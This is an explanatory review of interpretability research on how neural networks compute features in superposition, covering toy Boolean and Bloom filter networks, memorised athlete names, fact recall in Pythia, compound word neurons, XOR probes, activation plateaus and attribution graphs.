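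As space runs out, the networks rely more on approximate patterns, such as three positive weights and one negative. A single negative weight can do part of the work of a negative bias, and negative biases do become less common in longer formulas. The neurons that provide evidence against the formula change too. In short formulas, many have a pattern such as

ReLU(1 + 2x1 − x2 − x3 − x4).

This neuron outputs 0 when all four variables are true and 1 when x2, x3 or x4 is the only false one. It doesn't detect a false x1, so a different neuron has to do that. In longer formulas, patterns with two positive and two negative weights become more common.

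These neurons were essential for this task. In a network with 32 neurons and four clauses, the positive codes had largely formed by the second pass through the training data, when the error was still around 55%, no better than guessing. The error disappeared only after more of the negative neurons adopted the pattern above.

Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no "Plan B" once the codes stop fitting. The number of clauses without any code closely tracks the training error, both as formulas grow and across network sizes. But this is a correlation, and both would probably change with task size even if something else caused the errors. Removing codes from a trained network would test the conclusion more directly.

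The researchers also say these networks don't really achieve superposition, because errors begin at about one clause per neuron. They report that networks can handle many more clauses when each has only two variables, because more of the positive weights can then serve several clauses.

### Detecting active tokens with a binary code

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson studied a task with far more outputs than the network's residual stream has dimensions. The input is a sum of the vectors of a few randomly chosen tokens, each multiplied by a random positive coefficient. The network must give all the chosen tokens the same probability and every other token none, whatever the coefficients. Unlike Newgas's features, these tokens are already in superposition in the input.

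After training, the input weights fall into two clearly separate groups. The larger positive weights assign each token a codeword, which is a seemingly random set of neurons. The output weights are negative exactly where the input weights are positive, so each neuron lowers the outputs for the tokens that activate it.

Gibson proposes a construction that explains this subtraction. For a given neuron, let x be the sum of the coefficients of the active tokens whose codewords include it. The residual connection carries x forward, and the neuron subtracts ReLU(x − c), where c is no larger than the smallest coefficient. The result is c if at least one active token uses the neuron and 0 if none does. It no longer depends on the tokens' coefficients, so across all neurons it represents the union of the active codewords. Each token's output is then the number of neurons from its own codeword that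 are in the union.

For example, suppose token P has the codeword {1, 2, 3} and coefficient 0.5, and token Q has the codeword {3, 5, 8} and coefficient 0.9. Neuron 3 receives 1.4, neurons 1 and 2 receive 0.5, and neurons 5 and 8 receive 0.9. With c = 0.5, subtraction leaves all five at 0.5, and the union of the two codewords is {1, 2, 3, 5, 8}. P and Q both score three out of three. An absent token with the codeword {1, 4, 8} scores two, but an absent token with the codeword {1, 5, 8} also scores three.

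A Bloom filter can report an item that is absent, but it never misses one that is present. The trained network behaved the same way. On most inputs, it split nearly all the probability almost equally among the correct tokens. On a few, it gave a similar share to an extra token whose codeword was inside the union. Tokens with only one neuron outside the union received smaller amounts. The network could also handle more active tokens than it had seen in training.

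False positives are most likely when the active codewords overlap little, because their union is then large. Tokens that are active on the same input should therefore share neurons, although too much overlap across the whole vocabulary would make tokens hard to tell apart. Gibson notes that favouring overlap is the opposite of the usual aim of minimising interference.

### How the detection error depends on width

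The chance of a false positive falls exponentially as the network gets wider. By the standard analysis of Bloom filters, if s of m tokens are active, keeping the chance of any false positive below δ takes a width of about

d = 2.1 s ln(m/δ).

For 10 active tokens out of 50,000, this is about 320 neurons for a 1% chance of failure and 420 for a 0.01% chance, so making failures 100 times rarer takes only about 100 more neurons. With ordinary random directions, the squared error of a linear reading is proportional to 1/d, so making it 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many neurons. Gibson sees this as a reason to look for solutions that are almost always right instead of ones that always have a small error.

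The two measures are not equivalent. With 320 neurons, the best codewords have about 22 neurons each, and the union covers about half of an inactive token's codeword by chance. If we rescale the linear readings so that inactive tokens average 0 and active ones read 1, the typical error for an inactive token is about 0.21, compared with about 0.18 for random directions at the same width. The exponential gain comes from the softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. If the outputs are scaled up enough, the softmax can turn a gap of one neuron into a large difference in probability. The code has no such advantage by the epsilon-linear standard, and a later layer would need its own threshold to separate the tokens as well as the softmax does.

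Gibson's analysis of the trained network explains why tokens outside the union receive little probability, but not why the chosen tokens receive such equal shares. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Where the trained networks depart from the designs

Like the constructions by Hänni and colleagues and by Adler and Shavit, all these networks compute each result using a group of neurons that also help compute other results. In Newgas's networks, though, the group is the whole layer. The table compares how many neurons have positive weights for a given feature, or for all the variables in a given clause.

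| Network | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Newgas, 1,000 neurons | about 75% |
| Adler and colleagues, 64 neurons, four clauses | 22% |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 50 neurons | 11% |
| Design by Adler and Shavit for a million ANDs, about 20,000 neurons | 0.1% |

Part of this difference comes from size. A codeword of five neurons is 10% of a layer of 50 but only 0.025% of a layer of 20,000, so small networks cannot show whether training would find very sparse codes in large ones. Newgas's results are the best evidence that small size is not the only cause of dense solutions, because layers of up to 10,000 neurons still learned them. But those layers had only 100 features and did not receive noise from earlier layers, and such noise could make dense connections work less well.

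The constructions also use the same weight throughout a codeword, whereas the positive weights in Gibson's network vary. The variation does little harm there because clamping the sums at c removes differences in size as well as differences between coefficients. The network trained on the fourth power of the error also has uneven weights, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that both trained networks outperform the designed versions. In Newgas's network, by contrast, each of a neuron's input weights is close to one of two values.

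The trained networks use negative weights much more than the sparse designs do. The sparse universal AND layer, for example, has no negative input weights. Newgas's read-out needs negative weights to cancel the average effect of other features, and the networks of Adler and colleagues need them to recognise incomplete clauses.

Shi and colleagues say such examples motivate a theory of what training finds, but leave open which tasks and training methods lead to these solutions. The theoretical guarantees also concern the largest error on any allowed input, whereas training reduces an average. In the dense universal AND layer with 1,000 neurons, the typical error for an inactive pair is 0.11, but every input has 4,656 such pairs. If their errors are roughly independent and normally distributed, the largest will usually be around 0.4.

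## Memorised name pairs

In the logic experiments, researchers chose which functions the network had to compute. Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on the networks with 50 neurons for 100 functions, argues in a short post that language models face the same problem whenever they recall a fact. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", which is an AND of three features. GPT-2 also stores facts about Michael Phelps, and it can't attach all its facts about every Michael to the word "Michael", since it can represent only 30 to 100 features at a time, by Heimersheim's estimate from sparse autoencoders. The model therefore has to look facts up as needed, probably in its MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. If it stores more facts than those layers have neurons, they must compute more ANDs than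 they have neurons.

A member of the Google DeepMind team that had tried to reverse-engineer factual recall in 2023 replied in agreement and called this a key theme of that work. Another commenter thought computation in superposition was the new part of the idea. The commenter wrote that computer scientists in 2006 would already have known that many nearly perpendicular directions fit in one space, but not how to run many algorithms on top of one another in it.

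The argument requires a model to recognise more names than it has neurons, and nobody has made that count. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, the first post of the Google DeepMind study, only guess that a model like GPT-3, with 4.7 million neurons, knows more facts than it has neurons. This is a weaker condition, because a model can know many facts about each name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes two operations in an MLP layer: combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and retrieving what the model knows about that person. The first operation is an AND, and a single AND can give access to a dozen facts.

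### Voting for eight athletes

In *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, Rick and Kyle build a small version of the first operation. Their network has a separate input for each of eight first names and eight last names. Given one first name and one last name, it must output whether the pair is the name of one of eight famous athletes.

The first design has six neurons. Each reads the first and last names of four athletes with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both names in the input are among those it reads and 0 otherwise. Each athlete is assigned to three neurons. The score is the sum of the six neurons' outputs minus 2.5, and a positive score means "famous".

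| Input | Neurons that read the first name | Neurons that read the last name | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | −2.5 |

Neurons 1 and 3 give the wrong output for Peyton Ruth, because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth are both assigned to these two neurons. But no third neuron makes the same error, so the network gives the right answer.

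A binary code assigns athletes to neurons. Peyton Manning has the code 101, Babe Ruth 111 and Michael Jordan 000. Each digit has two neurons, one for athletes with a 1 in that position and one for athletes with a 0. One of these neurons activates whenever the first and last names have the same digit there, so the number of active neurons equals the number of matching digits. All three digits match only for a famous pair.

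With 64 athletes, each code needs six digits, because 2⁶ = 64. At two neurons per digit, this takes 12 neurons, compared with 64 if each athlete had one. The threshold rises to 5.5 votes. With four athletes, the code doesn't reduce the number of neurons, because its two digits take four.

These neurons work like those in the universal AND layer, except that Rick and Kyle require only one output and chose the groups so that each athlete's two names always belong to the same ones. A later layer could identify Babe Ruth by adding the votes of neurons 1, 2 and 3, which total three only for him. That makes Babe Ruth separable, but a linear reading of the votes should return 1 for three votes and 0 for fewer, and the best one has a maximum error of 1/3. A linear reading of the two names themselves has a maximum error of only 1/4, so the six neurons have not computed the eight ANDs by the epsilon-linear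 standard of Hänni and colleagues. With 64 athletes, the maximum error from reading the votes rises to 5/12.

### Scores that cancel

When Rick and Kyle trained a six-neuron network on the task, it only partly used the method they had designed. As in their design, a couple of neurons raised the output for famous name pairs. Other neurons worked in twos to lower the output for names that did not belong together.

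These neurons give each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. If Babe is +1, Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, then Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning add up to 0, while Peyton Ruth adds up to 1. Together, the two neurons compute the absolute value of this sum, as in the network of Elhage and colleagues. The result is 0 for a famous pair and at least 1 for any other pair.

Rick and Kyle then built a second network from these two neurons alone. It can memorise any number of pairs, provided that no name occurs in more than one of them. Even with a million pairs, the network makes only one comparison, using a list stored in its input weights, rather than packing a million ANDs into two neurons. A low neuron count is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Matching a million first names with a million last names takes about 18.5 million bits, the same as ordering a million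 outputs in Adler and Shavit's argument. The two-neuron network can store this much because it has a weight for each of the two million names, and each weight needs about 20 bits of precision to distinguish a million scores.

Both networks can accept a wrong pair when people on the list share names. Suppose the list contains Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith. In the first network, "Smith" and "Driver" must both cancel "Adam", and "Will" must cancel "Smith", so "Will" also cancels "Driver" and the network recognises Will Driver. The six-neuron network makes the same mistake because all four first names and surnames would need the same code. Both networks therefore solve a simpler problem than the one in Heimersheim's post, where names like "Michael" recur often.

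Rick and Kyle tested whether training could find the subtractive solution unaided. They used networks with two neurons and replaced the ReLU with a variant that lets a small part of each negative value through. Training reliably found the solution when it started with negative scores. Otherwise, it needed help, such as an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the randomness of small training batches, to escape worse solutions. They then added random noise to every parameter in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10% caused mistakes, but further training restored perfect accuracy. Above that level, more noise made recovery harder.

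The subtractive network also discards the athlete's identity. Every famous pair produces two zeros, so a later layer cannot distinguish Babe Ruth, who played baseball, from Peyton Manning, who played football. A language model that has to retrieve more facts about a person needs something closer to the additive network, whose votes differ between athletes. Rick and Kyle suspect that the purely additive method also occurs in practice, but they have not yet found it in a trained network.

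### The search for a lookup table in Pythia

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had looked for such a mechanism in a real language model two to three years earlier. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and the names of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention layers move the first name to the position of the last name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum of the two names into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. After the team removed everything else, these five layers still identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

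The simplest explanation was that individual neurons compute the ANDs, each for several athletes, and write everything the model knows about an athlete into the output at once. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

- The five layers should work independently. But cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
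- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation consisted of two years, his draft into the NBA and an Olympic Games.
- The neurons that write the sport should compute the AND themselves.

For the third test, the team compared a neuron's value on "Michael Jordan" with its values when one or both names were different:

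(both names) − (only Michael) − (only Jordan) + (neither).

This quantity is 0 for any weighted sum, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. In the typical neuron, only about 23% of the total arose in its own nonlinear function, so most of it must have come from earlier layers. The team warns against relying too heavily on this test, which involves several subjective choices, but together the three results make the simple account hard to defend.

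A second hypothesis was that the first layers "hash" each name, turning it into a nearly random vector unrelated to those of other names, and the later layers look up the sport. Hashing would solve a problem that also arises in the athlete networks. A neuron that adds up first and last names and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two pairs have the same total. If each full name first gets its own vector, the neuron can respond only to the two correct names. Hashing would also give Will Driver and Will Smith unrelated vectors, even though they share a first name.

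The model did break up the sums of names. By the team's measure, the outputs of most of the five layers were 60% to 70% of the way to having no additive structure. But a probe could already read the sport better than chance in the supposed hashing layers, whereas a pure hash would contain no information about sports. The probe's accuracy improved gradually, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones, which a pure hash would not do. The team concluded that a looser version of the hashing hypothesis might be partly true, but found it very hard to test.

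One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron seemed to have other uses, since it also responded to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

The task limits how much the study can reveal about superposition. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, more than 30 for each athlete, so the task alone did not force athletes to share neurons. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the model knows more than 50,000 facts overall, but they examined only one kind of fact. After six to seven months of full-time work, they had essentially given up on a neuron-level explanation.

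In the fourth post of the series, Google DeepMind argues that the network may contain little that people can interpret. In pure memorisation, facts about one athlete don't help with another, so no general property of a name leads to the answer. The values inside the network then need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. We can describe a neuron as a table, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network's output as a sum of many such tables, but this only restates what the network does. Anthropic had published some evidence in January 2023 that networks can store individual examples this way. When its researchers trained the toy models of Elhage and colleagues on small datasets, the models stored data points, rather than features, in superposition.

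The additive athlete network shows that a mechanism can be understandable even when its intermediate values have no meaning. The digits in its codes mean nothing, yet a few sentences explain how the network works. Google DeepMind allows for explanations like this, where the structure lies in how the tables combine, but says that each such hypothesis has many close variants and there is no efficient way to search through them.

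### How many facts an MLP layer can hold

Later work has made more progress on capacity than on the mechanism. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as a link from a key vector to a value vector. A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. Like Adler and Shavit, they assume a fixed number of bits per parameter and find that F facts with distinct keys and values need at least on the order of F log F parameters.

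A matrix can store facts without a nonlinear function. We take the outer product of each fact's value and key vectors, then add up the resulting matrices. Multiplying this sum by one key gives the right value plus interference from the other facts. With random vectors, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can hold about 5,000 facts. Once a model has a separate direction for Michael Jordan, it could therefore retrieve "basketball" without computing an AND, which is another reason to distinguish recognising a name from recalling facts about it.

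Garcia and colleagues add a nonlinearity by letting each neuron multiply two random weighted sums of its input, as the gated MLPs in current language models do in a similar way. The layer then approximates

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·x)²,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact i. If x is one of the keys, its own term has a weight of about 1, while every other weight is the square of a small overlap. For evenly spread keys and values, the gap between the right value and its nearest rival is at least about

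1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where m is the number of neurons, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. If C were 1, a layer with 4,000 neurons and vectors of length 1,000 could hold up to about 320,000 facts, or 80 per neuron. Models that assume one neuron per fact need more parameters as the number of facts grows.

In a transformer, the gap has to be well above zero, because the key that attention produces always contains some noise. Garcia and colleagues put trained fact-storing layers into a small transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens. The layers stored every fact once the smallest gap was positive, but the transformer did not recall them reliably until the gap was larger. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) had already found a trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how well a transformer can use them.

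These constructions support Heimersheim's view that the number of neurons need not limit the number of facts a model can store, but they do not show how trained models do it. Garcia and colleagues' best construction still needs six to ten times as many parameters as a trained layer that stores the same number of facts, and they tested it only in single-layer transformers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that attention heads often encode links between subjects and their attributes, so MLP layers are not the only place to look for stored facts.

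Interference could also help explain which facts a model gets wrong. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models recall as a signal competing with interference. The signal depends on how often a topic appears in training, and the interference depends on the size of the model. The resulting curve fits the data, but the paper presents it as a model inspired by superposition and says the data do not rule out other curves. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* looks for memorised content in the weights. It associates this content with directions in which changing the weights affects the loss on only a few examples. Directions that affect the loss on many examples contain more of the shared computation.

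### Neurons for single entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) seems to be evidence against shared neurons. The researchers looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or other entity whatever the prompt asks about it. They tested 200 popular entities in seven language models and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the best candidate neuron was in the first six of that model's 28 layers.

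Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with an X, gave the X the average vector of many entities and switched on the named entity's neuron. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a different entity's neuron or none. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which may inflate the success rate.

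The finding is compatible with superposition. One would expect a language model to use dedicated neurons for famous names, as the absolute value network did for its most important features. Yona and colleagues did not test whether an entity cell also helps to recognise rarer names. They describe these neurons as access points to facts that the model stores elsewhere, so the facts could still be spread over many neurons. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families.

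It is also not always clear that the neuron stands for an entity. For Obama and Paris, the researchers found the same neuron when they used most misspellings of the name or wrote it in other languages, which suggests that the neuron responds to more than a particular string of letters. But they also list one neuron for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another for Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third for Japan and the Empire of Japan. They measured each activation at the last token of the name, so in these cases the neuron may just be responding to the last word.

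## Circuits of features in language models

Compound words pose much the same problem as names. "Social security" means something that neither word means by itself, so a language model has to detect the pair, and there are far more pairs of words than neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found small groups of neurons that jointly detect such pairs. They believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

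### Compound words

They applied sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons, to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 21 compound words, they looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word with a different partner. A neuron for "social security", for example, should not respond to "social studies" or "national security".

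Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest responses would have hidden this variety, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

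Adding the activations of several neurons removes most of the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer activate on "social security" but mostly not on pairs that contain only one of the two words. Each also activates on other phrases, some more strongly than on "social security". These other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Rick and Kyle's additive athlete network combines its neurons in the same way.

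Word pairs are an ideal case for superposition because only one pair can end at any given token. At most one of these features is active at a time, no matter how many pairs a model knows, so they interfere very little with each other.

A probe may need three neurons even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three dedicated neurons, one for each property, so identifying such people would take all three. This explanation is less natural for the compound words, because the neurons respond to phrases that have no obvious property in common.

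The result is good evidence that neurons jointly represent word pairs, but weaker evidence that they compute them. The two word features are already enough to separate one phrase from all others, so separating it using the neurons doesn't show that they compute the pair. Applying Google DeepMind's test on athletes' names to the compound-word neurons would show how much of the AND they compute themselves.

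Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition in the weights. They argue that a neuron that detects one of many compressed features should have large input weights and a large negative bias. Suppose 100 features, only one of which is active at a time, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Projecting onto one feature's direction gives 1 for that feature and 0.998 for each neighbour. To output 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest, a neuron needs input weights of length 507 and a bias of about −506.

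They multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias and found that the early layers stood out, as they had predicted. This supports the idea that early layers assemble tokens into phrases, but it doesn't show that features share neurons. In the circle example, the features are in superposition but each neuron detects only one of them.

In the middle layers, some neurons seem to have a single role. One responds to French text, and another to "return" only in Go code. Fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) but by only 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such features are important enough to have a dedicated neuron, and harder to put in superposition because several can be active at once.

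### XORs that the model has no obvious use for

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) reported finding XORs of features in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, in experiments intended to show that they were not there. Hänni and colleagues later proposed to explain these XORs with their theorem on random layers.

Marks used about 3,000 statements about where cities are, half of them negations such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Some statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks trained probes on the residual stream in layer 14, at the full stop ending each statement. One probe detected the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for this property, which is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones.

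The right baseline here is 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that detects the OR of two features matches their XOR in three of the four cases. The XOR probe also kept working when Marks centred the negated and plain statements separately, which prevented a linear probe from detecting "not" itself.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. One commenter tried product reviews on a different model and got over 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR, though with low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70M, another group exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

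Marks tested whether the XORs were by-products of any wide layer by probing a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights, where such by-products should survive. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy. A commenter passed artificial inputs through ten random ReLU layers and found that XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

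Neither test rules out the theorem's explanation. The theorem requires that only a few features be active, but every feature in the commenter's inputs was nonzero. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable read-off vector exists, so a probe may not find it. Marks trained probes on about 2,400 statements in a 5,120-dimensional space, so a probe could easily have missed a faint signal.

Another possibility is that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on what else is present. Suppose feature A adds a vector v to the activations when B is absent, and v + δ when B is present, while B adds w. The activation vector is then

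Av + Bw + (A AND B)δ.

A probe can read the AND from δ, and therefore the XOR too, unless δ is a combination of v and w. The commenter who proposed this explanation gives the example of two features that rely on some of the same attention heads. Each head has a limited amount of attention to divide, so it contributes less to one feature when it also contributes to the other. The XORs would then be a side effect of this sharing, which can happen even when a network computes fewer functions than it has neurons.

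Marks favoured a different explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds up these weak signals. This explanation fits the shuffled model, which computes nothing useful. But Marks found it surprising that such weak signals could make a probe almost perfect.

The XORs seem to be weaker than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" lie roughly along the first and third directions of greatest variation in LLaMA's activations, while their XOR becomes visible only from about the sixth. This may explain why ordinary probes still work, even though a probe for A trained only on data without B would use both A and the XOR of A and B. Suppose A has strength 1, the XOR has strength 0.3 and the noise is the same in both directions. The probe weights each direction by its strength, so the total signal is 1 + 0.09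 without B. When B is present, the XOR reverses and the signal falls to 1 − 0.09, which still gives the right answer. If both had strength 1, the signal would fall to zero when B is present.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found the plateaus in GPT-2 small that Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of error correction. They ran the model on ten-token passages and, near the start of the model, rotated the last token's activation vector towards a random direction. The predicted probabilities for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

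Error correction would explain this. A random change is spread thinly over perhaps 20,000 features, so it has to be large before any one feature crosses its threshold. A change towards another real activation is concentrated in a few hundred features, so it should take effect sooner. The experiment seemed to confirm this prediction too, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, had introduced a better baseline for such comparisons, and the effects they found may account for much of the difference.

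A commenter objected that plateaus would appear even without superposition. Similar inputs often call for similar outputs, so a model that performs well can't be very sensitive to small changes around real activations. The random vectors don't occur in training, so nothing in training makes the model stable around them. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not show whether superposition was present, but replied that the objection doesn't explain how the model suppresses the changes. Perturbing the twelfth layer instead of the second removed the difference between real and random activations, which suggests that the layers in between produce it.

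*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traces activation plateaus to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. The experiments gradually change the model's internal activations for one input into those for another that differs only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". For some pairs, the output stays close to the first input's output, then switches abruptly to the second's. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated these plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus.

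The plateaus develop gradually, as each layer makes them flatter and the boundary between them sharper. A weak effect in each layer could add up to strong suppression of small deviations. If every layer removed 30% of a deviation, only about 3% would remain after ten layers. Hänni and colleagues' error-correcting layers round their features in a single step, so GPT-2 would have to correct errors differently.

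*Activation Plateaus* also finds that more neurons switch on or off near a boundary. But *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that regions of stable output appear much larger than regions in which the set of active neurons stays the same. Many neurons can therefore switch on or off without changing the output much.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with error correction of individual features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from features that sparse autoencoders found in the model. These activations do not have plateaus like those around real activations. If the model rounds each feature separately, a realistic combination of features should have a plateau too. The autoencoders may have found the wrong features or combined them unrealistically, or the plateaus may have another cause.

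### Drawing a circuit for one prediction

Probes and perturbations don't show how one feature leads to another. To trace these connections, researchers often replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few of its units active at a time:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), output ≈ Df + c.

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. The corresponding row of E determines what activates that feature, and the column of D is the vector the feature adds to the residual stream. The direct connection from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's column of D with the later feature's row of E. This number is called a virtual weight because the model does not store it.

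An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a particular output on a particular prompt. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to a later feature, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. An inactive feature contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. A similar calculation works for connections through attention once the prompt has determined which tokens attend to which. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so the calculation also needs an error term for the part of the MLP's output that the features don't reproduce.

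*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* works through an example in a transformer with one layer. The model has read the word ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN" and has to predict the final "E". Three paths contribute to the prediction:

| Path | Continuation with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Directly from the current token and its position | "Mrs" |
| Through attention | "ely" |
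| Through the MLP layer | "ATION" |

"E" does not get the highest score from any of the three paths, but it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all of them. As with the neurons for "social security", each contribution is ambiguous, and only the combination identifies the right answer.

The researchers then replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. With the error term included, the new model matches the original exactly. This match follows from the definition of the error term, so it doesn't measure how much the features explain by themselves.

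### Connections that mean nothing

An attribution graph covers one prompt at a time. To describe what a model does on every input, researchers would have to interpret its virtual weights, many of which are artifacts of superposition.

The residual stream of the one-layer model has 256 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in it typically overlap by about 0.06. Two unrelated features represented by unit vectors therefore have a virtual weight of about that size. If each of 4,096 features had ten real connections to 4,096 possible outputs, about 41,000 of the 16.8 million virtual weights would reflect real connections. By chance, about 45,000 of the others would exceed 0.19 in magnitude, three times the typical overlap.

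In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such weights in the compress-and-expand network of Elhage and colleagues. Each output should depend only on its own input, so any connection between different features is interference. They trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The real weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models.

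Discarding small weights doesn't reliably separate real weights from interference, because in a more complex toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many real weights were no larger than the interference. A more reliable test is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises, but 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections, far too many to test one by one. Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

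Interference weights still affect the model's behavior, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

In the one-layer transformer, for example, the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse, but the other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little harm.

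The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" and "E" in the first two places. The most effective weights were usually helpful, but a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages still had harmful weights among its most effective ones.

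Weights can also mislead for reasons other than interference. One feature responds to line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. Position also reaches this feature through attention, and the direct and attention contributions from position add up to a nearly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

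The one-layer model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out in full, compared with 2.9 million actual parameters. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, meaning the model assigned about 1% less probability to the correct token on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats, or about 10% less probability, but still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters.

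The 2.9 million parameters determine all 50 million of these weights, so much of what the weights describe must be repetition. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give a shorter description.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition, the method that Braun and colleagues tested on their network with 50 neurons, looks for circuits in the weights without first finding features in the activations. It writes the network's weights as a sum,

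W = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ,

and trains the components so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In stochastic parameter decomposition, a later version from 2025, each component of a weight matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

The network's output must stay the same when we remove any combination of the components it does not need. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. If one of these components added 5 to a neuron's input and another subtracted 5, removing both would leave the input unchanged, but removing only one would change it.

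Goodfire expects this requirement to prevent feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. The method can also treat attention and MLP layers in the same way, which has been difficult for activation-based methods. In a transformer trained on a toy task, it identified induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

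Its results on the network with 50 neurons are harder to interpret. The method split the input weights into 100 components, one for each feature, but did not divide the output weights. A critic objected that the input features barely overlapped in their 1,000 dimensions, so the interesting question was how 50 neurons produced 100 outputs, and the results showed nothing about this. One of the developers agreed that the unintended mixing term made the network a worse test than they had hoped.

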